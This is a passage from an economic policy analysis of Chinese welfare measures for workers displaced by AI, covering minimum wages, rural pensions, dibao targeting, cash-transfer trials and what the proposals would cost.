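The state could also narrow the gap without raising labour costs. Zhang Liyun of the China University of Labor Relations suggested subsidising the unavoidable costs of education and child-rearing. In the Shanghai example, a subsidy of 500 yuan a month to the family would reduce the take-home pay each earner needs by about 280 yuan. The state could also lower employers' payroll contributions. China Briefing estimates that employers pay around 37% on top of gross wages for social insurance and housing. Cutting that to 25% would let them raise pay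 by nearly 10% at no extra cost. Either measure would shift part of the cost to the public budget.

### Higher pay and higher spending

Supporters of higher minimum wages reply that if low-paid families spend their extra income, other firms will sell more and hire more. This matters in China, where household spending is weak.

Evidence from China gives good support to the first step of this argument. In *Consumption Response to Minimum Wages*, Dautović, Hau and Huang followed households between 2002 and 2009 and found that low-income families spent all the extra income they gained from a higher minimum wage. Families with children accounted for most of the effect, and much of the money went on health care and education. The researchers could not confirm any job losses, although Hau and Huang had found slower job growth in their study of manufacturers.

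But the effect on total spending depends on who pays the higher wage. If 100 yuan moves from a restaurant owner who would have spent 40 to a waiter who spends all of it, total spending rises by 60 yuan. If the restaurant raises its prices instead, and its customers are nearly as poor as the waiter, spending hardly changes. Any extra spending also goes to shops and clinics all over the city, while the restaurant bears the whole cost of the raise. Stronger demand can therefore offset some job losses elsewhere, but the restaurant still has the same incentive to automate.

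In an interview published on 7 June, Cai told China Economic Net that AI could support steady wage growth by raising productivity, but that more of the gains would go to owners of capital and the state would have to redistribute them. Doing this through wages is also difficult because the firms that gain most from AI are unlikely to be the ones paying the minimum wage. Restaurants, shops and security companies would pay much of the cost of a living wage, though AI may barely have changed their productivity. Taxes on profits or high incomes would redistribute the gains more directly.

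### Workers without an employer or a job

A minimum wage protects people only while they have paid work, and until recently in China that work had to be for a formal employer. Since July 2026, employers must also pay at least the local minimum to people who work past the legal retirement age, with or without an employment contract. This helps the older workers Cai worries about, if they can keep their jobs.

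Draft rules that the labour ministry published on 8 October would extend the minimum wage to many platform workers. The rules cover people who follow a platform's rules and instructions, and *National Business Daily* listed couriers, ride-hailing drivers, freight drivers and livestreamers as the main groups. These workers' pay would have to reach the local minimum after allowing for the cost of equipment they provide. According to Xinhua, the draft would also ban platforms from avoiding their obligations through layers of subcontractors or by persuading workers to register as independent businesses.

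Whether a platform complies with the minimum wage would depend largely on which hours count. A Shanghai courier might earn 5,000 yuan in a month, spend 600 on a scooter, battery and phone, and be logged in for 300 hours. The remaining 4,400 yuan is well above the monthly minimum, but it comes to less than 15 yuan an hour, far below the hourly minimum of 25. If the platform counts only the 170 hours the courier spends on deliveries, the rate rises to almost 26 yuan and the platform complies.

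The rules would still not cover freelancers who organise their own work, including many of the translators, writers and designers whose pay appears to have fallen after ChatGPT was released. A wage floor seems unlikely to help them, since clients can offer less for each piece of work or give it to an AI model instead.

A higher minimum wage would help unemployed people mainly by raising their unemployment insurance payments. Provinces usually set these payments at 70% to 80% of the local minimum wage, so raising the minimum by 100 yuan should add 70 to 80 yuan to the monthly benefit. Cai doesn't mention this link between his wage proposal and displaced workers. Graduates who have never had a job would not receive the payments, because they have not paid into the insurance fund, and a higher minimum could make some employers less willing to hire them.

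## Natural experiments with China's rural pension

Training and a higher minimum wage do little for people who are too old to retrain or whom nobody will hire. For older people, Cai proposes a basic pension that requires no contributions, and China has already tried a small version of it. In 2009 the government began paying 55 yuan a month to villagers aged 60 and over. The pension started in some counties up to three years before others, so economists could measure its effects. The payments made poor older people better off and probably healthier, but there is much less evidence that they would help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

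### From 55 yuan to 163 yuan

China set up a pension for state employees in 1951, while villagers relied on their collectives and families. The first rural pension pilots, in 1986, depended mainly on villagers' own contributions and attracted few members, according to *Heterogeneous Effects of Income on Physical and Mental Health of the Elderly*. The government stopped expanding them in 1998. In 2000, fewer than 5% of older villagers received a pension, about 43% were still working and 48% depended on their families.

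Under the New Rural Pension Scheme, launched in September 2009, the government paid the whole 55 yuan pension for members who were already 60, while younger members paid between 100 and 500 yuan a year into individual accounts. *The Power of Social Pensions* (Huang and Zhang, 2021) reports from official records that about 320 counties joined in 2009, 450 in 2010, 1,075 in 2011 and the rest in 2012. In 2014 the government merged the scheme with a similar one for townspeople outside formal employment, creating today's resident pension.

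The national minimum rose by 20 yuan in 2025 and, under the government's 2026 work report, by another 20 yuan this year, to 163 yuan a month. That is about 2% of GDP per person. Most pensioners get somewhat more because of local top-ups and their own accounts. The labour ministry's figures for 2023 imply an average of about 220 yuan a month in the resident scheme and about 3,700 yuan in the employees' scheme.

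At the end of 2025, 188.2 million people drew the resident pension and 152.2 million the employees' pension, according to the civil affairs ministry's bulletin on ageing. The resident minimum grew by 16% that year and employees' pensions by only 2%, but 2% of 3,700 yuan is 74 yuan, so the gap in yuan still widened. Pressure for larger increases is growing. Trivium China's *Policymakers may be weighing more substantial rural pension hikes* (2026) reported that the China Association of Social Security, a think tank, held a symposium in April that called for higher rural pensions.

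Rural dibao lines are three to four times the minimum pension. For 2026, Hunan's civil affairs department set a guide level of 520 yuan a month, Xinyang's civil affairs bureau (2026) proposed 598 yuan, and Chongqing's civil affairs bureau set 645 yuan. A villager with only the minimum pension is therefore very poor by local officials' standard and can apply for dibao as well. About 15 million older people were receiving dibao at the end of 2025.

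For the poorest older people, the value of a higher pension depends on whether officials count it as income in the means test for dibao. Suppose a widow lives alone on a pension of 163 yuan in a county with a dibao line of 598 yuan. If the county counts her pension, she receives 435 yuan of dibao, and a pension increase of 100 yuan cuts her dibao by 100 yuan. Shanghai's government tells officials to exclude the centrally set basic pension, so she would keep the whole increase there. A rise in the basic pension would reach the poorest throughout China only if every local government applied that rule.

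### What Cai's change would alter

Besides meeting the fifteen-year contribution rule, a resident who wants the pension at 60 must have joined the scheme, which is voluntary. The monthly payment is

pension = basic pension + (individual account ÷ 139)

Someone who paid 200 yuan a year for fifteen years would have 3,000 yuan in the account, before interest and subsidies. That would add about 22 yuan a month to the basic pension of 163 yuan.

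The fifteen-year rule has mattered little so far, because people aged 45 to 59 when the scheme began in 2009 had to pay only for the years left before they turned 60. The youngest of them reached 60 in 2024, so the full requirement is only now starting to apply to most new pensioners. Cai's change would help people who never joined or who stopped paying, and their number could grow.

Official figures don't show how many older people get no pension. China had 323.4 million people aged 60 and over at the end of 2025, but the two schemes together had about 340 million pensioners. The second number is larger because many women in the employees' scheme retired at 50 or 55 and are not yet 60.

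The scheme's early years support Cai's wish to drop conditions. At first, villagers over 60 could draw the pension only if their adult children joined and contributed. Many of the children were working elsewhere and could not enrol, which excluded their parents and slowed the scheme's expansion. An official in charge of the scheme told Huang and Zhang that the government had dropped the rule to cover more older people.

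A basic pension is harder to provide "equally and unconditionally" to people who already have an employees' pension. If the state paid them the basic pension on top, a retired factory worker on 3,700 yuan would gain about 4%, the number of recipients would grow by some 135 million, and the public budget would have to cover the cost. The state could instead pay the first 163 yuan of the worker's existing pension. Everyone would then formally have the same basic pension, but the worker's total would not change. Many countries with non-contributory pensions take the simpler course of excluding people who have a good pension from elsewhere. That would suit Cai's aim of protecting people with gaps in their records, though it would not be unconditional.

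"Equally" also raises the question of local top-ups. In 2025 governments within Fujian budgeted 11.3 billion yuan for the resident pension, compared with 4.5 billion from the centre, according to Fujian's assessment of the central subsidy. Shanghai gave each resident pensioner a one-off holiday payment of 400 yuan this year, worth almost two and a half months of the national minimum, under a notice from the city's human resources and finance bureaus (2026). Making the pension equal across the country would mean raising it a long way in poor provinces or stopping rich ones from adding to it. Cai probably means only that everyone in a place should qualify on the same terms.

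He also does not say what would happen to the individual accounts. If nobody needs a contribution record, some villagers will stop paying in. Those paying the lowest contributions would lose little, but those who now save more through the scheme could reach 60 with a smaller pension than under the present rules.

### Two ways to isolate the effect

Pensioners are older than non-pensioners, so differences between them may be due to age rather than the pension. One solution, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is to compare people just below and just above 60. A villager aged 59 years and ten months is much like one aged 60 years and two months, except that only the older one can draw the pension. A sudden jump in health or spending at 60 is therefore probably due to the money.

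Since not everyone over 60 takes the pension, researchers divide the jump in an outcome at 60 by the jump in the share of people drawing a pension. If the share of people in good health is two percentage points higher just above 60, and the share drawing a pension is 50 points higher, the pension is estimated to raise each extra pensioner's chance of good health by four points.

*How and to what extent can pensions facilitate increased use* points out that farmers usually carry on as before when they turn 60. The method therefore suits them, but it would fail for office workers, who often retire at about that age and lose their wages and daily routine. It works less well for villagers with city jobs than for farmers, because some employers let workers go at 60. It also measures what happens to people soon after they turn 60, so it provides little evidence about 80-year-olds.

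The other design uses the gradual spread of the scheme. Like the county comparisons in the minimum wage studies, it sets the change in places that have just joined against the change over the same period in places that have not. Huang and Zhang did this for more than 70,000 survey responses from over 300 counties between 2010 and 2013, using the equation

Y = β0 + β1 × NRPS + county effect + year effect + personal characteristics + error

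where Y is an outcome such as income, and NRPS is 1 if the county had joined by that year and 0 if it had not. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. What remains, β1, is the average change that came with the pension.

Officials spread the first group of counties across the country and then favoured central and western regions, rather than choosing by lottery, so early counties might have been developing differently anyway. Huang and Zhang found no significant difference in earlier trends in GDP per person, government budgets or savings. They also tested for effects as if the scheme had started two to four years earlier than it did, when there should have been none. Only one of 21 tests found an effect, and chance alone would produce about two at the loose threshold they used. These results are reassuring, but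 later work has shown that the study's method can mislead when effects grow over time and counties that joined early serve as the comparison for those that joined late.

### Income, work and health

The table gives Huang and Zhang's main estimates for rural people old enough to draw the pension and for those aged 45 to 59. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Change after a county joined | Aged 60 and over | Aged 45 to 59 |
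|---|---|---|
| Household receives a pension | +25 points | (+0.9 points) |
| Household income | +18% | (+6%) |
| Food spending | +9.6% | (+3.6%) |
| Total spending | (+5.8%) | (−0.3%) |
| Doing any work | −3.0 points | (−2.6 points) |
| Doing farm work | −3.6 points | −5.8 points |
| Doing non-farm work | (+0.6 points) | +3.3 points |
| Disabled | −3.2 points | (−1.0 points) |
| Underweight | −1.7 points | (no change) |
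| In fair or poor health, by own account | (−1.6 points) | (−1.0 points) |

The estimated 18% rise in income is suspiciously large. Half of the older villagers' households had an income of no more than about 200 yuan a month per person. Someone living alone on that amount would gain 27.5% from a pension of 55 yuan. But the share of households with a pension rose by only 25 percentage points, so the average gain should have been about 7%, and less in larger households. Huang and Zhang attribute the size of the estimate to very poor people, whose income could more than double with an extra 55 yuan. When they dropped the poorest 8%, the estimate fell to about 10%. Some pensioners also didn't know they were receiving a pension, which would make the 25 points too low. It is safe to conclude that incomes rose, but the 18% figure is uncertain.

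Spending on food rose, but this result, like those for disability, weight and overall work, meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. Total spending may not have changed. Older people did less farm work, which often means growing their own food, so they probably bought more of what they ate.

People aged 45 to 59 were too young to draw the pension, yet their farm work fell by more than the pensioners' did. Huang and Zhang suggest that this group took paid jobs because they expected a better income later and needed cash for their contributions. A contribution of 100 yuan a year seems a weak reason to leave farming. Young and middle-aged villagers were moving into other work all over China in those years, and the comparison between counties may not have fully removed that trend.

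Huang and Zhang used a separate survey of very old people, whose average age was about 84, and found that the pension cut deaths by 2.2 percentage points a year, or about 12%. Deaths fell only after a county joined the program. Most of the decline was in deaths of people without a severe disease, which better food and less heavy work could plausibly prevent. These rural people were extremely poor, with a median household income of 90 yuan a month per person in 2005. Still, the difference between them and older city dwellers, who could not draw the pension, was too uncertain to rule out chance.

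Studies with other designs also find health gains, but not for every measure. *Social Pension Scheme and Health Inequality* found a significant jump in villagers' health at 60. *The effect of social pension on health-related quality of life* compared people in 2011 and 2018, matching scheme members with similar non-members. Physical functioning, the ability to do daily tasks and self-rated mental health improved by two or three points, while five other scores did not change. People without schooling in poor areas benefited most. Huang and Zhang found no effect on smoking or hospital visits, so better medical care does not seem to explain the gains.

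Researchers disagree about how the pension affects cognition. Lingguo Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Health Implications of Social Pensions*, found that it improved cognition, physical health and mood. Plamen Nikolov and Md Shahadath Hossain (2023), in *Do Pension Benefits Accelerate Cognitive Decline in Late Adulthood?*, found that pensioners' memory got worse, especially their ability to recall words after a delay. They attributed this to people being less mentally active after they stop working. Both effects could be real, since money can improve nutrition while retirement reduces mental activity. A pension without a work test makes it easier to stop working, though it would not force anyone to do so.

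All these estimates come from payments that were small even by village standards, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the basic pension rose to, say, 500 yuan, when many more people might give up work. They also concern poor farmers in the years after 2009, and none of the pensions was a response to AI. The gains were largest where people had least, which is a good reason to raise the lowest pensions but not to pay the same sum to a retired civil servant, whose diet and workload would not change.

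### Families and the South African comparison

Older people's children may gain too, if they no longer have to send as much money home. Huang and Zhang found no significant change in private transfers to pensioners. But in *The Impact of Social Pensions on Intergenerational Relationships*, Xi Chen, Karen Eggleston and Ang Sun (2018) found a reduction when they compared people around the age of 60 in two provinces, poor Guizhou and richer Shandong. Older parents there also became less likely to live with their adult sons. The effects were much larger in Guizhou, a difference that a national average may obscure.

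South Africa's old-age pension is non-contributory but means-tested, so it is less universal than Cai's proposal. In the 1990s it paid about twice the median income per person among black households, whereas China's 55 yuan was little more than a quarter of the median income for older villagers. Robert Jensen found that each extra rand of pension reduced the money pensioners received from relatives by 0.25 to 0.30 rand. At that rate, a Chinese pension increase of 300 yuan a month would save the family 75 to 90 yuan and leave the parent more than 200 yuan better off.

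*Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers*, by Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood (2009), followed South African households over several years. When someone in the household began to draw the pension, working-age members became more likely to have a job, mainly because they could move away to find one. The pension could support them until their first wages arrived, and a grandparent could look after the children. An earlier study, which compared different households at a single point in time, had found that working-age men in pensioners' households worked less. Following the same households is the better method, because families with a pensioner may differ from others. For example, an unemployed son may move in with a parent who has a pension.

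Huang and Zhang report that after a county joined the rural pension scheme, children became more likely to stay in school and to be cared for by their grandparents. *How Rural Pensions in the PRC Impact Older Persons' Well-being*, published by the Asian Development Bank's Development Asia, also reports that the pension gave families more freedom to choose where to live.

### Could a pension help displaced workers?

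China's experience gives only weak support to the hope that older workers will retire and leave their jobs to younger ones. Older villagers gave up farm work, but that doesn't create vacancies for workers such as programmers. They did not cut back on non-farm work, where doing less might have made room for others. A pension of 163 yuan is also far too small to make a security guard on 3,000 yuan a month leave.

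The government wants older people to work longer and is raising the retirement age in stages. The July rules extended the minimum wage to people working past that age and guaranteed them injury insurance for the first time, as Caixin Global's *Beijing Moves to Protect Over-Age Employees as Pension System Undergoes Reform* (2026) reported. A larger basic pension would be more useful as support for workers in their sixties who lose a job and can't find another.

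Lighter family duties are a more promising route. A worker whose factory closes can more easily take a six-month course in another city if their parents have enough to live on and can look after a grandchild. Sons and their wives would probably gain most, because sons are more likely to live with and support their parents, while married daughters usually move out, according to VoxChina, a website on which economists summarise research about China. The South African results show that a large pension can free workers in this way. At its current level, China's pension is likely to have only a small effect, and it would do nothing for a displaced designer in Shanghai whose parents already have employees' pensions.

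Cai puts more weight on saving, because he expects people who worry less about old age to spend more, which would support jobs. The rural pension allows a rough test, because it gave villagers aged 45 to 59 the unexpected prospect of a pension. If Cai is right, they should have saved less and spent more. Their total spending did not measurably change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of several per cent. Perhaps 55 yuan was too little to reassure them. Pensioners did spend more on food, so a higher pension could raise consumption directly by giving money to people who need it.

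A promised pension also has to be credible to change how much a 45-year-old saves. Many villagers were slow to join in 2009 because they remembered the collapse of the earlier rural scheme. Caixin Global's *China's Retirement Age Overhaul Triggers Confidence Crisis Among Workers, Study Shows* (2026) reports that the move to later retirement has again weakened trust. In the survey experiment it describes, researchers showed workers infographics about the change, made to look like local government posts on social media, and then asked how confident they were of receiving their full pension. Workers with such doubts would probably find an increase paid to their parents this year more convincing than a better pension promised for 2045.

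## Cash-transfer trials and the targeting of the minimum living allowance

A basic pension for older people would not help a 35-year-old who has lost a job and run out of savings. That person's last resort is dibao, the minimum living allowance, which Cai wants to raise and extend to more people. Household surveys suggest that dibao has long missed most of the people who qualify, and this is a better reason to extend it than any change AI has caused. Trials of unconditional cash transfers suggest that larger payments would ease hardship and reduce work only modestly, but would not help displaced workers get better jobs.

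### Dibao in 2026

At the end of September 2026, the average dibao line was 851 yuan a month per person in cities and 640 yuan in the countryside, according to the civil affairs ministry. A year earlier, the lines were 828 and 616 yuan, according to the Inner Mongolian news site Northnews (2025). The urban line is about a tenth of GDP per person.

Local governments set the income line for the minimum living allowance based on what residents spend. Under the provincial guidance that Xinyang's civil affairs bureau follows, the urban line should be 30% to 40% of the previous year's average consumption per person in the city, and the rural line 35% to 45% of the rural average. If AI reduced incomes and people spent less, officials would have no reason under this formula to raise the line just when more people needed help.

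Dibao had 39.35 million recipients in mid-2026, according to *People's Daily*'s *Two Figures Above 20% Attest to the Strength of Social Assistance* (2026). That is about 2.8% of the population. The total has fallen by nearly half since 2011, when there were about 50 million rural recipients and 23 million urban ones. Rising incomes and stricter checks probably both contributed. Older people make up more than a third of today's recipients, and many of the others are ill or disabled.

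Dibao's savings limit can delay help for months. Since July, Shanghai's civil affairs and finance bureaus have set the dibao income line at 1,690 yuan a month per person, with 2,200 yuan for children and students. Savings must be below 40,560 yuan per person, which is two years of dibao at the adult rate. The limit is 44,616 yuan per person in households of one or two people, and higher for older and disabled people. A single programmer with 100,000 yuan in the bank who spends 6,000 yuan a month would wait more than nine months to qualify. A programmer whose partner earns 5,000 yuan a month would not qualify, because the couple's income is 2,500 yuan each, which is above the line.

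Migrants face another obstacle. Under the Social Assistance Law, in force since 1 July, people apply where their household is registered, according to Hohhot's civil affairs bureau. Places with the means may gradually let holders of residence permits apply where they live. A courier from rural Anhui who loses work in Shanghai may therefore have to apply in Anhui, where the line is much lower.

### Who receives dibao and who misses out

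In *Unconditional Cash Transfers in China*, Golan, Sicular and Umapathi (2017) used a household survey of nine provinces from 2007 to 2009 to estimate each household's income without dibao, the minimum living allowance, and compared it with the local eligibility line. Of every 1,000 villagers in 2009, about 39 had incomes below the line and 30 received dibao, but only about four were in both groups. About 86% of recipients were therefore ineligible (errors of inclusion), and about 89% of eligible villagers received nothing (errors of exclusion).

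| Share of people, by how researchers judged eligibility | Inclusion error | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, 2007, by income | 94% | 94% |
| Rural, 2009, by income | 86% | 89% |
| Rural, 2009, by visible hardship | 83% | 84% |
| Urban, earlier data, by income | 43% | 71% |

There were 30 places for 39 eligible people, so a shortage of places explains about nine of the 35 exclusions. The rest happened because dibao went to people who were not eligible. The urban figures come from a 2006 study by Shaohua Chen, Martin Ravallion and Youjuan Wang, which Golan and colleagues cite. They imply that the cities had places for only about half of their eligible residents, so a lack of places did more harm there than poor selection.

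Some of the rural error may come from the survey, because farm income is hard to measure. A family with a sick parent can also be in trouble while its income is above the line. In 2007, 35% of rural dibao households had a disabled member, compared with 12% of other households, so officials were clearly considering more than income. Golan and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they identified the visible features that made a household more likely to receive dibao, such as disability, poor health and a lack of appliances. They then ranked all households by those features and found that most of the highest-ranked ones did not receive dibao, as the third row of the table shows.

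Village leaders often chose whom to invite to apply. Chinese newspapers reported so many abuses that they had standard names for the different kinds, including "relationship dibao" for payments to officials' friends and relatives. In its own review, the ministry put mistaken payments at only 4%, but it did not explain how it reached that figure.

Later studies agree that targeting errors are high but differ on how much they matter. Kakwani, Li and colleagues found very low targeting accuracy in 2013 data and concluded that rural dibao had a negative social rate of return. A 2020 study by He and colleagues, using a survey that followed families between 2010 and 2014, also found high error but judged that the money generally reached people in need. Both could be right, since a payment to a family just above the eligibility line counts as an error even if the family is still poor.

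The newest of these surveys is twelve years old, and administration has changed since then. *Hubei Daily* (2025) reported that officials in that province now compare records across departments to find poor households, and have cut the approval time from 22 working days to ten. According to Huanqiu's *Two Ministries Allocate 141 Billion Yuan in Assistance Funds for 2026*, the ministry calls the national approach "big data plus iron soles", meaning database checks followed by home visits. Computer checks are good at catching recipients who own a second flat, so inclusion errors have probably fallen. The checks reduce exclusion errors only if officials also use them to look for people who never applied.

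### How much could AI add to the error?

Cai says that AI is making it impractical to identify who should receive help. The surveys show that identification was already failing badly more than ten years before ChatGPT, because officials could not measure farm incomes, had too few places to give out and sometimes favoured people they knew, problems that did not depend on which skills would survive new technology.

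AI could make the income test harder to apply by pushing more people into irregular work. Suppose a freelance designer in Shanghai earns 6,000 yuan in one month and nothing in the next two. The three-month average of 2,000 yuan a month is above the eligibility line, but the designer's income is below it in two of those months, so whether the designer qualifies depends on the period officials choose. A household whose income keeps crossing the line will often be paid late or for too long.

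A displaced city worker is probably easier to assess than a farmer. Wages, pension contributions and platform earnings leave electronic records, while food that farmers produce for themselves does not. AI may also help officials compare those records. Nearly all the error that researchers have measured therefore comes from long-standing administrative failures, and AI seems likely to add mainly errors in timing.

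Cai's recommendation to widen dibao is stronger than his reason for it. Golan and colleagues simulated an increase in the rural dibao budget to about two and a half times its 2009 level. Spending the extra money on higher payments to existing recipients cut the poverty rate by at most 3%. Spending it on new recipients, all of them eligible, cut the rate by more than 5% and reduced the poverty gap (the sum needed to lift every poor person to the poverty line) by 24%. This advantage disappeared if officials picked the new recipients at random. Widening dibao therefore works best if officials can identify poor people reasonably well, which Cai doubts they can do.

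Between 2009 and 2015 the government increased the rural budget by almost exactly the amount in the simulation, but spent most of the increase on larger payments rather than on reaching more people. The number of recipients has fallen since then. Cai wants dibao both to reach more people and to pay more. The evidence for reaching more people is better, but that aim is also further from what officials have been doing.

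### The American trial

Surveys of dibao cannot show how people would behave if they received much more money with no means test. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2025) provides the best evidence on this for a rich country. Two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people chosen by lottery in two US states. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. All participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

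Recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and the share of recipients in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar the household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and slightly more than before on education and durable goods. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

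The job-search results matter most for Cai's proposals, because he wants social security to give displaced workers time to wait and retrain. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard models of job search, this could lead to better jobs or simply to longer unemployment. In the American trial, recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, and the jobs they eventually took were no better. The researchers asked detailed questions about pay and conditions and could rule out even small improvements. They also found no significant rise in degrees, although younger recipients may have studied more.

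This result is discouraging, but the trial tested only cash. Pathways to Work, a US government evidence review that rates the trial's design highly, notes that 58% of participants already had jobs at the start. Few were like a translator whose whole occupation was shrinking, who might be able to take a long course if six months of living costs were covered. The result suggests that China should link income support to good training and not expect the support alone to lead people to train.

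Smaller payments may have less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues describe two other American trials, which paid $333 and $400 a month and found no significant effect on employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 122 American pilots in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But many of those pilots were small, and the trial by Vivalt and colleagues deserves more weight than most because of its size, length and detailed data.

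### The Kenyan trial

Only a trial that pays everyone in a place can show what happens to local businesses and wages. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) studied 295 poor villages in rural Kenya, divided by lottery into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult was promised about $0.75 a day for twelve years. In another 80, adults got the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 they got about $500 in a lump sum. The remaining 100 villages received nothing.

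After nearly two years, people in the villages promised twelve years of payments worked as many hours in total as people in the villages without payments. They did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses, mostly small shops. Their villages had 25% more non-farm businesses, and the net revenue of all village enterprises was about 50% higher. Households consumed about 5% more, with food making up nearly all of the increase, and reported less depression.

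Adults in the two-year villages had by then received about as much money as those in the twelve-year villages, but fewer new businesses had opened there. The statistical evidence for this difference is not strong, but it makes sense that people take more risks when they know the payments will continue. The lump sum helped business at least as much as the twelve-year promise did, but improved mental health less.

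The pandemic then tested the payments as insurance. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than other villagers, but lost the extra income from their new businesses. Of these results, this one comes from conditions most like the shock Cai fears. It suggests that a regular payment can help people stay fed and healthy even when it cannot protect their livelihoods.

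### What carries over to China

Recipients in China would probably also spend most of the money, since poor households there have urgent needs too. This supports Cai's hope that wider benefits would raise consumption. A business boom like the one in Kenya is much less likely. Most households in the Kenyan villages had gone hungry in the previous year and had few shops nearby, whereas Chinese villagers can order almost anything online. Many dibao recipients are also too old or ill to open a business. The Kenyan money came from a charity, so it added to local demand without taking any away. Taxpayers would have to fund at least part of a Chinese scheme, and they would then spend less.

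The American participants resemble China's displaced workers more closely in age, but they lived in a richer country, and their payment came on top of whatever they earned. Dibao shrinks as earnings rise. For someone living alone, the rule is

payment = dibao line − (withdrawal rate × income)

Officially, dibao payments fall by one yuan for each yuan a recipient earns. At the average urban line of 851 yuan a month, a person who earns 300 yuan receives 551 yuan, and a person who earns 700 yuan receives 151 yuan, so both end up with 851 yuan. Applied strictly, this rule would discourage part-time work far more than a basic income would, but Ravallion and Chen estimated that urban recipients lost only 12 to 14 yuan of benefit for each extra 100 yuan they earned. Many places pay fixed amounts by tier, so a small rise in earnings may not change the payment.

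With a withdrawal rate of zero, the formula would give everyone 851 yuan a month whatever they earned, which would be a universal basic income. Cai wants only a wider and more generous dibao, and lowering the official withdrawal rate to 50% would be one way to provide it. The person earning 700 yuan would then receive 501 yuan, and people would stay eligible until they earned 1,702 yuan a month. More people would qualify, and all of them would be better off if they worked more. Officials would still have to measure incomes, but misjudging someone's income by 100 yuan would change the payment by only 50 yuan.

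The new law takes a smaller step by recognising families with incomes below 1.5 times the dibao line (about 1,277 yuan per person at the urban average) and families with heavy unavoidable costs such as medical bills. CCTV News's *Social Assistance Law Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that these families used to face a "cliff", because a slightly higher income cut them off from most help. CCTV's *Focus Interview* described a couple in Anhui who earned too much for traditional assistance because they both had jobs, but had spent their savings on treatment for premature twins. They received a large one-off payment.

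Families in these two groups can get help with medical costs, schooling, housing or finding work, but not the monthly dibao payment. Extending that payment to everyone below 1.5 times the line would be a modest version of what Cai proposes, and would reach some households that AI had pushed into badly paid work. Yicai reported in September that the ministry plans to identify recipients more precisely between 2026 and 2030. More precise checks could find many of the eligible people whom dibao has missed, but only if local officials have the money to pay them.

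## Public accounts: what the proposals would cost and who would pay

Raising the resident pension to the average rural dibao line would cost about 900 billion yuan a year, or 0.64% of GDP. China could afford this, although the cost will grow as the population ages. Cai suggests paying for wider welfare partly by borrowing against the productivity gains he expects from AI, which is riskier than raising the pension.

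### The cost of a higher pension

The annual cost of an increase is

recipients × monthly increase × 12

The resident scheme had 188.2 million pensioners at the end of 2025. They receive a little over 240 yuan a month on average, according to a commentary from the Beijing Macroeconomic Think Tank (2026). This year's rise of 20 yuan a month costs 188.2 million × 20 × 12, or about 45 billion yuan a year.

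China's state planning agency, the NDRC, put 2025 GDP at 140.19 trillion yuan in its *Report on the 2025 Plan for National Economic and Social Development and the Draft 2026 Plan* (2026). The table assumes public spending is 33.9% of GDP, Cai's figure for 2020, or about 47.5 trillion yuan. The share is probably lower now, which would make the percentages in the fourth column slightly higher.

| Change in average monthly pension | Annual cost, billion yuan | Share of GDP | Share of public spending | Share of GDP in 2035 |
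|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan more | 45 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| From 240 to 640 yuan (rural dibao line) | 903 | 0.64% | 1.9% | 0.84% |
| From 240 to 1,000 yuan | 1,716 | 1.22% | 3.6% | 1.60% |

The 2035 column is a rough projection. It assumes that the population aged 60 and over grows by 10 million a year until then, slightly less than in 2025, and that the same share of older people draw the resident pension. The scheme would then have about 246 million pensioners. The number could be lower, because more older people will by then have worked in cities and earned an employees' pension.

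The column also assumes that the extra payment grows as fast as GDP. If the extra payment rose only with prices while the economy grew by 4% a year, the increase to 640 yuan would cost 0.57% of GDP in 2035, a smaller share than today. But a pension linked to the dibao line would have to rise with living standards.

In an IMF working paper, *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China*, Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg (2026) report similar results. They put the present cost of the resident scheme at about 0.4% of GDP and estimate that doubling its benefits would add 0.6% by 2050. Their model omits rural contributions because they are too small to change the totals much. Making the pension non-contributory, as Cai proposes, would therefore cost little for existing members, and nearly all the expense would come from paying them more.

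The employees' scheme is a much bigger problem. Bonthuis and colleagues expect total pension spending to rise from 5.4% of GDP to 11.9% by 2050, even with the later retirement ages China has already adopted. There will also be fewer workers to pay for it. China had 21 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in 2024, and the ratio should double by 2041. If it rises steadily, it would be about 34 in 2035.

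The cost could more than double if Cai's phrase "all older people equally" includes the 135 million or so people over 60 who already have an employees' pension. Paying them 640 yuan a month would add 1.04 trillion yuan, bringing the total to about 1.4% of GDP.

### Dibao, training and wages

Expanding dibao would cost less because it has only 39.35 million recipients. Paying each of them 100 yuan more a month would cost 47 billion yuan a year. Adding another 39 million people at an average of 500 yuan a month would cost about 236 billion yuan a year, or 0.17% of GDP. A universal basic income at the average urban dibao line of 851 yuan a month would cost 14.3 trillion yuan a year, about 10% of GDP and three-tenths of public spending. On cost alone, it makes sense that Cai borrows ideas from basic income without proposing one.

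The cost of training depends on how long people study. Training 10 million people a year at 12,000 yuan each would cost 120 billion yuan. Paying each trainee 2,000 yuan a month in living expenses for six months would double the total to 240 billion. Chinese officials can run short courses cheaply partly because they don't have to support trainees for long.

A living wage would have a lower direct cost to the state, since employers and their customers would pay most of it. The government would pay for raises for its own low-paid staff and contractors, and possibly for subsidies to firms that could not afford the increase.

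### What Chinese economists have estimated

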